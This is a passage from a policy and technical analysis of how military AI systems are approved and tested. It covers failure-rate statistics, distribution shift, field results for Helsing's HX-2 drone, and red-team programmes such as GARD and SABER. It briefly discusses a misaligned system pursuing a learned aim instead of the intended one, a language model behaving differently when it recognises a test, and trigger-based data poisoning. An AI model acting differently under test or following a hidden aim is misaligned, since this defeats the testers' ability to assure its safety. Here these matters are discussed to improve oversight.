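In June 2026 President Trump went further in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He replaced a Biden-era policy on AI in national security and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that held back adoption. He also ordered the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and called for a review of it every year after that. An annual review makes sense because the technology changes quickly and DoD took more than a decade to replace the 2012 version. The update was due by September 3,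 2026, but no public report has confirmed a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest known.

Senator Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to object to the pace of the rewrite (Gallego, 2026). According to DefenseScoop, he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded system into causing such an incident. He also asked how the new directive would guard against the dangers of acting on decision-support systems' targeting recommendations, which the 2023 version leaves out.

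The administration says that speed and assurance are compatible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents robust, steerable and controllable systems as one of the memorandum's aims. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour "to pursue a given set of objectives". This is close to alignment in the broad sense and is a more demanding goal than the "model objectivity" that Hegseth told the department to measure.

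Kane and Chaudhry are right that nobody is in charge of assurance as a whole, but the memorandum does assign some of the work. It gave the defense secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if money is available. Standard methods would help testers compare one supplier's model with another's, but they would not create a new approval, because the memorandum names no official who must refuse a system that fails.

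### What Congress has done

Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, requires DoD to form a team under the Chief Digital and AI Office to assess AI models across the department. The team has until June 2027 to produce a common framework covering areas such as performance, testing and security. By then, DoD will have been under orders for 17 months to field new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Section 1535 sets up a steering committee of senior officials to study more advanced AI, including systems that might match or exceed people at most tasks, and to propose how DoD should evaluate and control it.

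Both sections create a legal duty to prepare, which the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive, but neither stops a system from entering service in the meantime. Section 1061, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the defense secretary to notify Congress when the department waives the existing senior review for an autonomous weapon. These notices won't cover decision-support systems, which need no waiver.

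The act for fiscal year 2027 could change more, but Congress had not passed it by early December 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the Directive 3000.09 review and criteria for testing into law. The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. Systems would have to record how they selected targets and let operators supervise them, intervene and shut them down. DoD would also have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

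The draft would make the operational test director responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the new duty would mean little without more staff. The Arms Control Association reports that the House committee's version would tell DoD to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave the details to the department. The House version would therefore leave the safeguards largely to policy rather than statute, and a later secretary could undo them without asking Congress.

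### What auditors found in ten AI projects

The best public evidence of what programmes do in practice, rather than what the formal rules require, is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. It examined how DoD applies "Responsible AI", the department's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for this effort, including oversight, verification and monitoring in use.

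GAO surveyed ten parts of DoD and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as DoD's five armed services, three agencies that handle intelligence or weapons threats, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six of the ten had identified risks in operational use.

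The four projects without matching requirements are the most worrying result. Testers check a system against its requirements, so they will probably never test a safeguard that isn't written as one. The answers from the four respondents who had identified no operational risks are harder to interpret. Their systems may have been harmless or too new to assess, or the respondents may not have looked for risks.

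GAO chose the ten cases in its survey and warned that they do not represent the department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably had more. Officials described their own projects between June and August 2025, before Hegseth issued his AI strategy, so the results cannot show what the strategy changed. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review for GAO, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, and nine of the ten parts of DoD had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

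GAO's findings on the central office do not depend on the sample. The division that runs Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were still unfinished. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said the council could have helped with problems they ran into during those months.

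Some obstacles would remain even with a full staff. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much targeting work takes place. An Air Force respondent said commercial suppliers reveal too little about their data and models. Testers who cannot see how a supplier trained a model have to rely on the model's behaviour in trials, so the number and realism of those trials matter more.

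Czyz told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction, so a programme that ignores them breaks no binding rule. GAO recommended that DoD write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. DoD agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by October 22, 2026.

### The British procedure and the duty to review new weapons

The United Kingdom requires approval for a broader range of systems. Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams must assess the ethical risks of their work, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The target-nomination system would have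 to go through this process in Britain, but would not be subject to the closest US equivalent, the senior review. However, JSP 936 is the ministry's own policy, so ministers could relax it without a vote in Parliament.

Britain also has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article lets each state design its own procedure and does not require it to publish the result. The United States has signed the protocol but never ratified it, and conducts its legal reviews as a matter of policy.

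Article 36 may reach further than the American directive, because "means or method of warfare" could include software that changes how an army chooses its targets. The text does not settle this, and lawyers disagree. If the duty does apply to such software, reviewers face a problem that the drafters did not have in 1977. A rifle stays the same after lawyers approve it, but a supplier may replace the model inside a targeting system several times a year, and each time someone has to decide whether the army has acquired a new means of warfare.

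## How many tests it takes to bound a failure rate

Those who approve a military system usually have to judge how often it will fail from a count of trials and failures. If the target-nomination system makes no mistakes in 299 test cases, its true failure rate could be zero, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 150. Testers can't determine the exact rate, but they can rule out rates at which a run without mistakes would be very unlikely.

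### The zero-failure formula

Suppose that a system fails each trial with probability p. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers choose α, the largest chance they will accept that a system this bad passes by luck, and run enough trials to make

(1 − p)^n ≤ α

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), a negative number that reverses the inequality, gives the number of trials:

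n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

With the usual α of 5% and a p of 1 in 100, n must be at least −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07, so testers need 299 trials. If the system passes them all, testers can exclude failure rates above 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. For small rates, n is close to 3 divided by p, so a limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many trials.

One failure raises the number by more than half. A bad system can now pass in two ways, with no failures or with a single failure at any of n points, so testers need

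(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ α

| Failure rate to exclude at 95% confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Testers have to decide before they start how many failures they will allow. If they keep sending a failed model back for slight changes and repeating the 299 trials, a bad model will eventually pass. A system that fails 1 time in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing any one round, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten rounds. Good systems can also fail the test by chance. One with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the limit, will fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time.

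The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100 or worse would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. A system that passes is not necessarily 95% likely to be within the limit, because that also depends on how likely it was to be within the limit before testing.

By this standard, the military benchmarks for language models are small. A perfect score on WARBENCH's 136 scenarios would rule out violation rates above about 1 in 46, and a perfect score on ARMOR's 519 questions would rule out error rates above about 1 in 174. No model got a perfect score on either benchmark, and even a perfect score would support these bounds only if the test items were a random sample of the cases the model would handle in use.

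### The load for the target-nomination system

The specification for the target-nomination system tolerates stale data in 1 nomination in 100, an ignored instruction or an invented source in 1 in 1,000, and a protected site in 1 in 10,000. Testing 299 cases without an error is therefore enough only for the stale-data limit. A system that passes this test may still err once in 100 nominations, which is once a day at the planned rate of 100 nominations a day. If commanders raised its output to 1,000 a day, the same error rate would produce about ten errors a day.

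Testers can check the same nominations for all four kinds of failure, so the strictest limit sets the size of the test at 29,956 nominations, none of them a protected site. Collecting these in live use would take 300 days. But Hegseth wants new commercial models fielded within 30 days of release. If the programme replaced its model every 30 days, each version would make at most 3,000 nominations. That is just enough to support the 1-in-1,000 claims by the version's last day of service, but only a tenth of the number required for the strictest claim.

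Testers would instead have to run stored cases through each new version before the military fields it. At one case a second, the run would take a little over eight hours. Judging the answers would take far longer. If a person spends ten minutes on each nomination, one version needs about 5,000 hours of checking, or 21 people working eight hours a day for all 30 days. Checking this one system would occupy almost half the staff Hegseth left to the director of operational testing, and they would finish as the next version arrived.

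If testers already have a verified map of the region, a program can check for protected sites, so people need to judge only 2,995 cases for ignored instructions and invented sources. Two or three people could do that in a month.

### When the formula holds

The formula works if the trials are independent, the cases come from real use, the system stays the same and the judges recognise every failure. Each of these conditions is hard to meet when testing military AI.

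The assumption of independence fails most easily, because test data usually comes in batches. Images from one drone flight have the same light, terrain and camera. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a batch and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. If 3,000 images come from 30 flights of 100 images each, and ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9 and the images give about as much information as 275 independent trials. A run with no failures then rules out failure rates above about 1 in 92, whereas it would rule out rates above 1 in 1,000 if the images were independent. Testers cannot estimate ρ from a run with no failures, so they need other evidence for it.

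Failures can cluster because of the software as well as the data. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that makes several mistakes in a row when driving conditions suddenly change. A first failure can also corrupt a program's internal state and so cause the next one. They show that assuming that test results are independent is sometimes harmless and sometimes far too optimistic. In some cases, a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few, because a system whose failures come in rare bursts will produce long clean runs, whereas a few isolated failures are evidence against bursts.

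Drawing test cases from real use is harder for an army than for most testers, since it may not know where or whom it will fight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on its environment. The same operating system may run well at one site and badly at another, and they knew of no way to predict reliability in one environment from results in another. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, treats it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions missing from their training data.

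Each new version of a model also breaks the condition that the system stays fixed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that tests support a reliability claim only for the same version of the software. The count of tests therefore has to start again from zero even after a repair. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempt to fix one fault can add another, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. The Department of Defense concedes in its testing guidebook that rapid changes make it hard to generalise from particular tests.

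A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next version. For someone who starts with no opinion about the supplier and sees it succeed in all n attempts, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 12 monthly versions that all met the requirement, that chance is 13/14, which leaves about a 7% chance that the next version will not meet it. The formula assumes that every version is equally likely to succeed, which is optimistic when a supplier changes its training methods.

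Missed failures make the test results look better than they were. If judges catch only half of all failures, excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 5,990 clean trials instead of 2,995. If they can't recognise some kind of failure at all, no number of trials will reveal it. It may also be hard to find out whether the system was right. When an analyst rejects a nominated target, for example, nobody strikes it, and the testers may never learn whether it was real.

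Vague records cause a related problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows this for a monitor that can override a self-driving car. The monitor may intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should. If the log records only that the monitor failed, without saying how, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A targeting log that records only "wrong nomination" would similarly fail to distinguish nominating an empty field from nominating a clinic.

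### Why copies of one model fail together

Analysts at a hundred headquarters will make different mistakes, but copies of one model have the same parameters and the same weaknesses, so a decoy that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. Small differences in wording or settings may vary the answers, but they do not remove a weakness learned in training.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. Suppose the copies make 10,000 nominations a day between them and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. If the errors are independent, there will be about ten a day, and people can investigate each one. But the average would be the same if 99 days passed without an error and then the enemy introduced a new decoy that caused 1,000 errors in one day. Testers who sampled ten of those hundred days at random would have a 90% chance of missing the bad one. Both patterns would meet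 a specification that limits only the average, so the specification should also limit how many errors may occur in one day or from one cause.

Using a second model as a checker brings the same difficulty. If the first model errs in 1 case in 100 and the checker misses 1 error in 100, the pair will let through 1 error in 10,000 cases, provided the two fail independently. Under that condition, two tests of 299 cases might replace one test of 29,956. If both models fail on the same hard images, the pair could be no better than the first model alone.

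Experiments with conventional software suggest that programs rarely fail independently, even when different people wrote them. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the others are more likely to fail too. Two commercial language models trained on much of the same internet text have even more in common than programs written by different people.

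Testers could measure how often the two models fail together, but this takes as many trials as testing the pair as a single system. Butler and Finelli conclude that there is no shortcut. In one of their examples, engineers could watch a system for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, decide that its parts failed independently, and overestimate its reliability several hundredfold.

### The classic limits

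Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA, wrote about systems such as flight controls, which may have to keep the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. That is about one failure every ten billion hours, so testers would wait more than a million years to see a single failure if they ran one copy of the system, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Another approach is to find and remove faults one at a time and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the program would have reached the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the last fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years of testing.

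Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command-and-control system. After 40 failures and repairs, its estimated average time to the next failure was 289 hours. Reaching the 130th failure took nearly 12 times as much running time, and by then the average had risen less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures tend to be found and fixed first, and the remaining ones are hard to find because they rarely cause a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for some period without failure, the chance that it will survive another period of the same length is only 50%.

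The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock on how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected.

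Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on the same routes. But it collected these miles while carrying passengers, so the public took the risk before the evidence was available. Armed forces could also gather evidence while using their systems in service, but they would have to do it during a war.

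Kalra and Paddock had expected a few million miles to be enough to show a low rate of injuries and crashes, because these are far more common than deaths. Testers of the nomination system could likewise learn a lot from frequent minor errors, but only if these rise and fall with serious ones. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns against using the rate at which human drivers take over as a measure of safety, because drivers who trust a better car may fail to intervene when they should. A fall in the number of nominations that analysts reject could be misleading for the same reason.

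Testing is still useful despite these results. The one-in-a-billion requirements come from civil aviation, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that armed forces often accept lower safety in exchange for an advantage over the enemy. An organised test programme could test the nomination system against its limits. A limit of one in a million, for example on nominating a friendly headquarters, would need about three million clean cases. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that testers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not all, and that where they can, merely following a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

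### Ways to test less

Testers can save the most trials by concentrating on the cases where the system is likely to fail. In stratified testing, they divide the cases into groups and bound the failure rate in each. Suppose that 2% of the nomination system's possible targets lie close to a protected site, and that the system can nominate a protected site by mistake only in those cases. An overall limit of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to a limit of 1 in 200 near the sites, which testers can establish with 598 failure-free cases instead of 29,956.

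Importance sampling takes this further. Testers include dangerous cases far more often than they occur in use, then reduce the weight of each failure in those cases by the same factor. Suppose smoke drifts over a decoy in 1 of every 1,000 real cases, but in 500 of 1,000 test cases. Each failure in smoke then counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the system fails 50 of the smoke cases and none of the others, its estimated failure rate in use is 1 in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 cases would include one smoke case on average.

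Both methods depend on knowing how common the dangerous cases will be, which the enemy can change. If enemy crews park their launchers beside clinics, and the share of targets near protected sites rises from 2% to 20%, the same system could nominate a protected site once in 1,000 times, ten times the limit. Testers can report the failure rate for each group separately, so that commanders can recalculate the overall rate when the enemy changes tactics.

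Accelerated testing runs cases faster than they would arrive in service. Butler and Finelli calculated that it saves little time for a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. But if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, a test that would otherwise take more than a million years takes 16 months. Software that nominates targets is closer to the system with one input a day. The speed is useful only if a stored case tests the system as a live one would. Butler and Finelli also note that working out the right answer often takes longer than running the program.

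A realistic trial of an autonomous drone may require a flight, so fast testing requires a simulator. A simulator can run thousands of flights overnight and include situations too dangerous to stage, but these runs bound only the failure rate in simulation. If the simulated smoke is thinner than real smoke, or the simulated enemy less inventive than a real one, a million more runs will only estimate the wrong failure rate more precisely. Testers therefore need some live trials to check whether the system fails in the same situations in real flights as in the simulator.

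Bayesian methods let an assessor use evidence from outside the trials. The assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each failure rate is before testing, and updates it with the results. When the trials produce few or no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor who picks a prior that favors low rates may be assuming what the tests were meant to check.

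Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for less. Zhao and colleagues require only a confidence θ that the system already meets some ambitious goal ε, and then use the most pessimistic prior that fits that belief. When there are no failures, this prior places probability θ exactly at the goal and all the rest just above p, the limit that the assessor wants to claim. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

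θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem, with a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the cars met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. If the goal for the nomination system were one protected site in a million nominations, an assessor would need about 7,500 cases with 90% prior confidence or 51,900 with 10%, instead of 29,956.

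The saving depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Nobody can yet inspect the design of a large neural network and conclude that it is probably a hundred times better than required. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the confidence on a simple safety mechanism that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. In the nomination system, this could be a conventional program that blocks any point inside a listed site. The check would stay the same when the supplier changed the model. But it would cover only the sites on its list, and a new model could send the check kinds of cases it had not handled before. The method also cannot support a claim stricter than the goal, however many trials succeed.

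Testing can be futile if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system. Salako and Zhao show that if the assessor also doubts that the trials are independent, good results will eventually lower that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini similarly conclude that someone who wants to claim a million hours between failures after a thousand hours of testing must have more or less believed the claim from the start.

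### Why misalignment is the hard case

All these methods need a known relationship between how often a system fails in tests and how often it will fail in use. When failures come from unreliability, testers can often establish that relationship. For example, if a model misreads 1 blurred image in 50, testers can estimate how many blurred images it will process in use and calculate the expected number of errors.

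A misaligned system may fail at a different rate in use than in tests. Let s be the share of cases in which the intended aim and the learned aim call for different actions, and r the chance that the system then follows the learned aim. Its failure rate is s × r, and s may differ greatly between tests and use. In the coin experiment, s was zero during training, so the program could have completed 29,956 training courses without a failure, and the formula would have excluded failure rates above 1 in 10,000.

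Testers can raise s on purpose by using pairs of sharp old images and blurred recent ones, as in the nomination system's specification. If the model drops the target in all 299 varied cases of this kind, they can be 95% confident that it follows the wrong aim in at most 1 in 100 such cases. To estimate the failure rate in use, they would also need to know how often old images will be sharper than new ones. An enemy who discovers that the model prefers sharper images can make this happen every day by leaving launchers in the open until a drone has photographed them, then moving them under smoke.

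The value of r can also change if a language model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. And the 299 cases put a bound on only one wrong aim, which somebody had to think of first.

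## Testing under battlefield conditions

A failure rate measured in tests holds in the field only if conditions there resemble those in the tests. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained or tested and those in which it is used. In war, the shift may come from new terrain, another season, a replacement sensor, unfamiliar enemy equipment or an opponent who has worked out what the system looks for.

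In 2021, the US Air Force described a severe case in which an experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, but poorly on data from a second sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, quoted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, said the program was right about 25% of the time with the second sensor, although it reported 90% confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. He did not say how many images the test used or how accurate the program had been with the first sensor, so the size of the drop is unknown.

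Other shifts are gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists dirt building up on a sensor, slow changes in a landscape and updates to a sensor's software. Models cannot reliably detect that their input has become unfamiliar, so they may give no warning when their accuracy falls.

A shift can also happen inside the operating envelope. The target-nomination system is approved for farmland in daylight, but if testers used only summer images, they don't know how it performs after the harvest, when bare soil replaces the crops around a launcher.

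### Held-out data

The cheapest test uses held-out data, which developers set aside before training and use only for scoring. It shows whether a model has learned something general or just memorised its training examples. According to the National Academies, it can also expose hostile tampering that lowers a model's overall performance.

Developers often pick test images at random from the same collection as the training images. Both sets then show the same places and seasons through the same sensors, so any shortcut the model learns from the training images also works on the test images. Testers learn more if they keep a whole condition out of the training data, for example by training on spring and summer flights and testing on autumn ones.

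Military developers can't set aside test data that nobody has recorded. Developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but pictures of Chinese or Russian air-defence missiles from many angles are much harder to get. Military developers therefore increasingly generate artificial images, though the software that makes these images limits their quality.

### Simulation, and how to check a simulator

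A simulator can produce weather, terrain and enemy equipment for which no recordings exist. But a system trained in one may learn its quirks. If every simulated launcher casts the same hard-edged shadow, a model may learn to look for the shadow, much as the program in the coin experiment learned to run to the right. Further tests in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake, because the model would still score well by looking for the shadow.

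A simulator can also leave out something that decides the result. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation but performed differently in a real aircraft with a safety pilot on board. Josh Wallin of CNAS, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, said that test pilots switched the program off in response to many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited developers in simulation. The manoeuvres may have been physically sound, since the problem Wallin describes is partly whether pilots will accept them. The simulated victories were still poor evidence of what the program would achieve with a pilot who could overrule it.

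Testers check a simulator by using it to predict the results of live trials that its builders have not seen, then running those trials and comparing the results. They need to compare the conditions in which the system fails as well as how often it fails. Suppose a simulator predicts that a drone will succeed 90% of the time and fail mainly in fog, while the real drone also succeeds 90% of the time but fails mainly in glare. A commander who relied on the simulator would ground the drone in fog and fly it in glare, where it is more likely to fail. A good match holds only for the conditions that testers compared, and they have to repeat the check when the simulator or the system changes.

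The F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment shows how long it can take to build a simulator for testing. The work was harder than expected, and managers abandoned the first design and started again, according to Schmidt, Guertin and Robert in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. The second version became a model for other simulators and let the aircraft enter full-rate production. But the manufacturer had already built more than 1,000 aircraft by the time the simulator was ready, so the faults it helped to find were more expensive to fix.

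That simulator mainly had to reproduce aircraft, missiles and sensors, and engineers understand the physics of these well. But an AI system may react to visual details that no engineer thought important enough to model. Schmidt and colleagues warn that an unvalidated simulator can create false confidence.

### Hardware in the loop

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the system's real computer, and often its sensors and radios, to a simulated world. This can reveal faults that a simulation on laboratory computers would miss, such as images that arrive too late or a model that loses accuracy when engineers compress it to fit a small processor.

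Engineers can also use the set-up to corrupt the data deliberately. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) says that data in the field suffers from noise, dropouts and faulty equipment, and that theory does not yet explain well the behaviour of many models under these conditions. The models' failures are often abrupt and hard to anticipate, so testers have to find them by trial. However, the terrain and the enemy are still simulated, and any errors in the simulation remain.

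### Live exercises and the gap between trials and combat

Live exercises add real weather, crews and other machines. In July 2025 the US Navy tested autonomous boats from two companies off California. Reuters reported that August that one boat stalled and, while officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat from the other company struck it, vaulted over its deck and fell back into the water. Testing each boat alone would not have shown how the second would respond to a stalled boat in its path.

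Success in a live exercise can be harder to interpret than failure. Marine Technology News' *Romulus USV Passes Critical Military Test* (2026) relays the shipbuilder HII's announcement that two of its autonomous boats had completed sea trials, including tests in degraded conditions. The announcement does not give the number of runs or interventions, so a buyer cannot calculate a failure rate.

The best-documented gap between trials and combat concerns the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing. Its software can identify a target, and once the pilot confirms it, the drone flies the rest of the way by itself. In December 2025 Carsten Breuer, the head of Germany's armed forces, said the drone had achieved a hit probability above 90% in tests (Kohanets and Frolova, *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*). Helsing reported rates close to 100% in trials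 in Germany, Britain and Kenya. But in Ukraine the drone reached its target in 5 of 14 deployments, or 36%, according to German defence ministry information described in Politico's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026).

Helsing replied that the sample was too small to support a conclusion. It is too small for a precise estimate, because 5 hits in 14 launches are consistent with any true hit rate from about 13% to 65% at 95% confidence. But a drone with a true hit rate of 90% would score five or fewer hits in less than one in 500,000 sets of 14 launches. The result is therefore strong evidence of a gap between trial and battlefield performance, provided that the launches were independent and the drones were the same as those in the trials.

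Some of Helsing's HX-2 drones tested in Ukraine lacked AI components for guidance and for finding targets, according to an internal German presentation cited in The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Helsing calls the document unverified. Kyiv Post reports that, according to the same presentation, only 25% of the drones could launch in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment. Sources quoted in Militarnyi's *WELT* blamed the launch failures on mechanical problems with the catapult.

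Accounts of the 14 deployments also differ on the cause. Politico's documents mainly cite technical faults, including unstable video and a limited ability to find targets, while Defence24's *Germany bets big on kamikaze drones with a spotty record in Ukraine* points to Russian jamming. The 36% figure therefore measures how the whole weapon performed in its surroundings. A commander planning a strike needs that number, but it does not show how well the AI recognises targets.

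DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) shows how several small problems can combine to stop a mission. The crew chose a day with a good forecast, but the motor did not start at first because the drone had trouble connecting to the ground station. After takeoff, cloud moved in and the pilot had difficulty navigating, so the crew aborted the mission. On a later flight, in better weather, they hit a truck. The crew's commander also said the software could not tell whether a target had already been destroyed, a weakness that a trial using only intact targets would not have exposed.

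Later reports are more favourable but include few figures. DraftIDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* reports that soldiers in one Ukrainian brigade put the hit rate at about 80%, but it relays Ukrainian state media and gives no number of launches. Helsing has said it delivers several hundred drones a month to Ukraine, yet it told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

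In November 2026 the HX-2 attack drone completed trials with live warheads in Germany. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that this brought it a step closer to first deliveries. Germany's firm orders so far cover only the drones needed for qualification, according to *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (Großwald, 2026).

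### Red teams and hostile interference

An enemy can deliberately create a distribution shift by using camouflage and decoys, feeding a sensor false signals (such as a fake satellite-navigation position) or poisoning the training data. In a well-known experiment that the National Academies cite, researchers slightly altered a stop sign, and an image classifier classified it as a speed-limit sign.

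Testers use a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to look for such weaknesses. Even a skilled red team will struggle to find poisoning that takes effect only when a secret trigger appears in the model's input, because nobody can try every possible trigger. The National Academies recommend making the data hard to access and running software that monitors for unusual drops in performance. Testers can then plant their own trigger and check whether that software detects the failure.

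DARPA's first large programme on such attacks was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2021) describes the programme's testbed for comparing defences. DOT&E, the operational test director's office, also lists a software toolbox for attacking and defending models, and a set of images for studying printed patches that fool object detectors in real scenes. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA later passed technology from the programme to the Chief Digital and AI Office.

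These tools make experiments repeatable, but researchers have mostly tried the attacks in controlled settings. According to DARPA's *SABER* page, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, and the risks to fielded systems "remain largely unknown". Ordinary threats may matter more for now. The National Academies point out that stolen access, software flaws and network attacks are often more dangerous than the newer attacks on AI.

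SABER, the successor programme, is meant to build a red team that can attack complete military systems. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack the surroundings, the sensors or the data links. The plan, set out by Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, has two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone. Each includes four experiments in which the red team combines physical tricks, attacks on the AI, hacking and electronic warfare. The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as

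R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If an attack slows the vehicle from an average of 20 km/h to 10 km/h, P is 0.5. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the three weights add up to 1. The goal is to raise R by 40% between the first experiment and the last.

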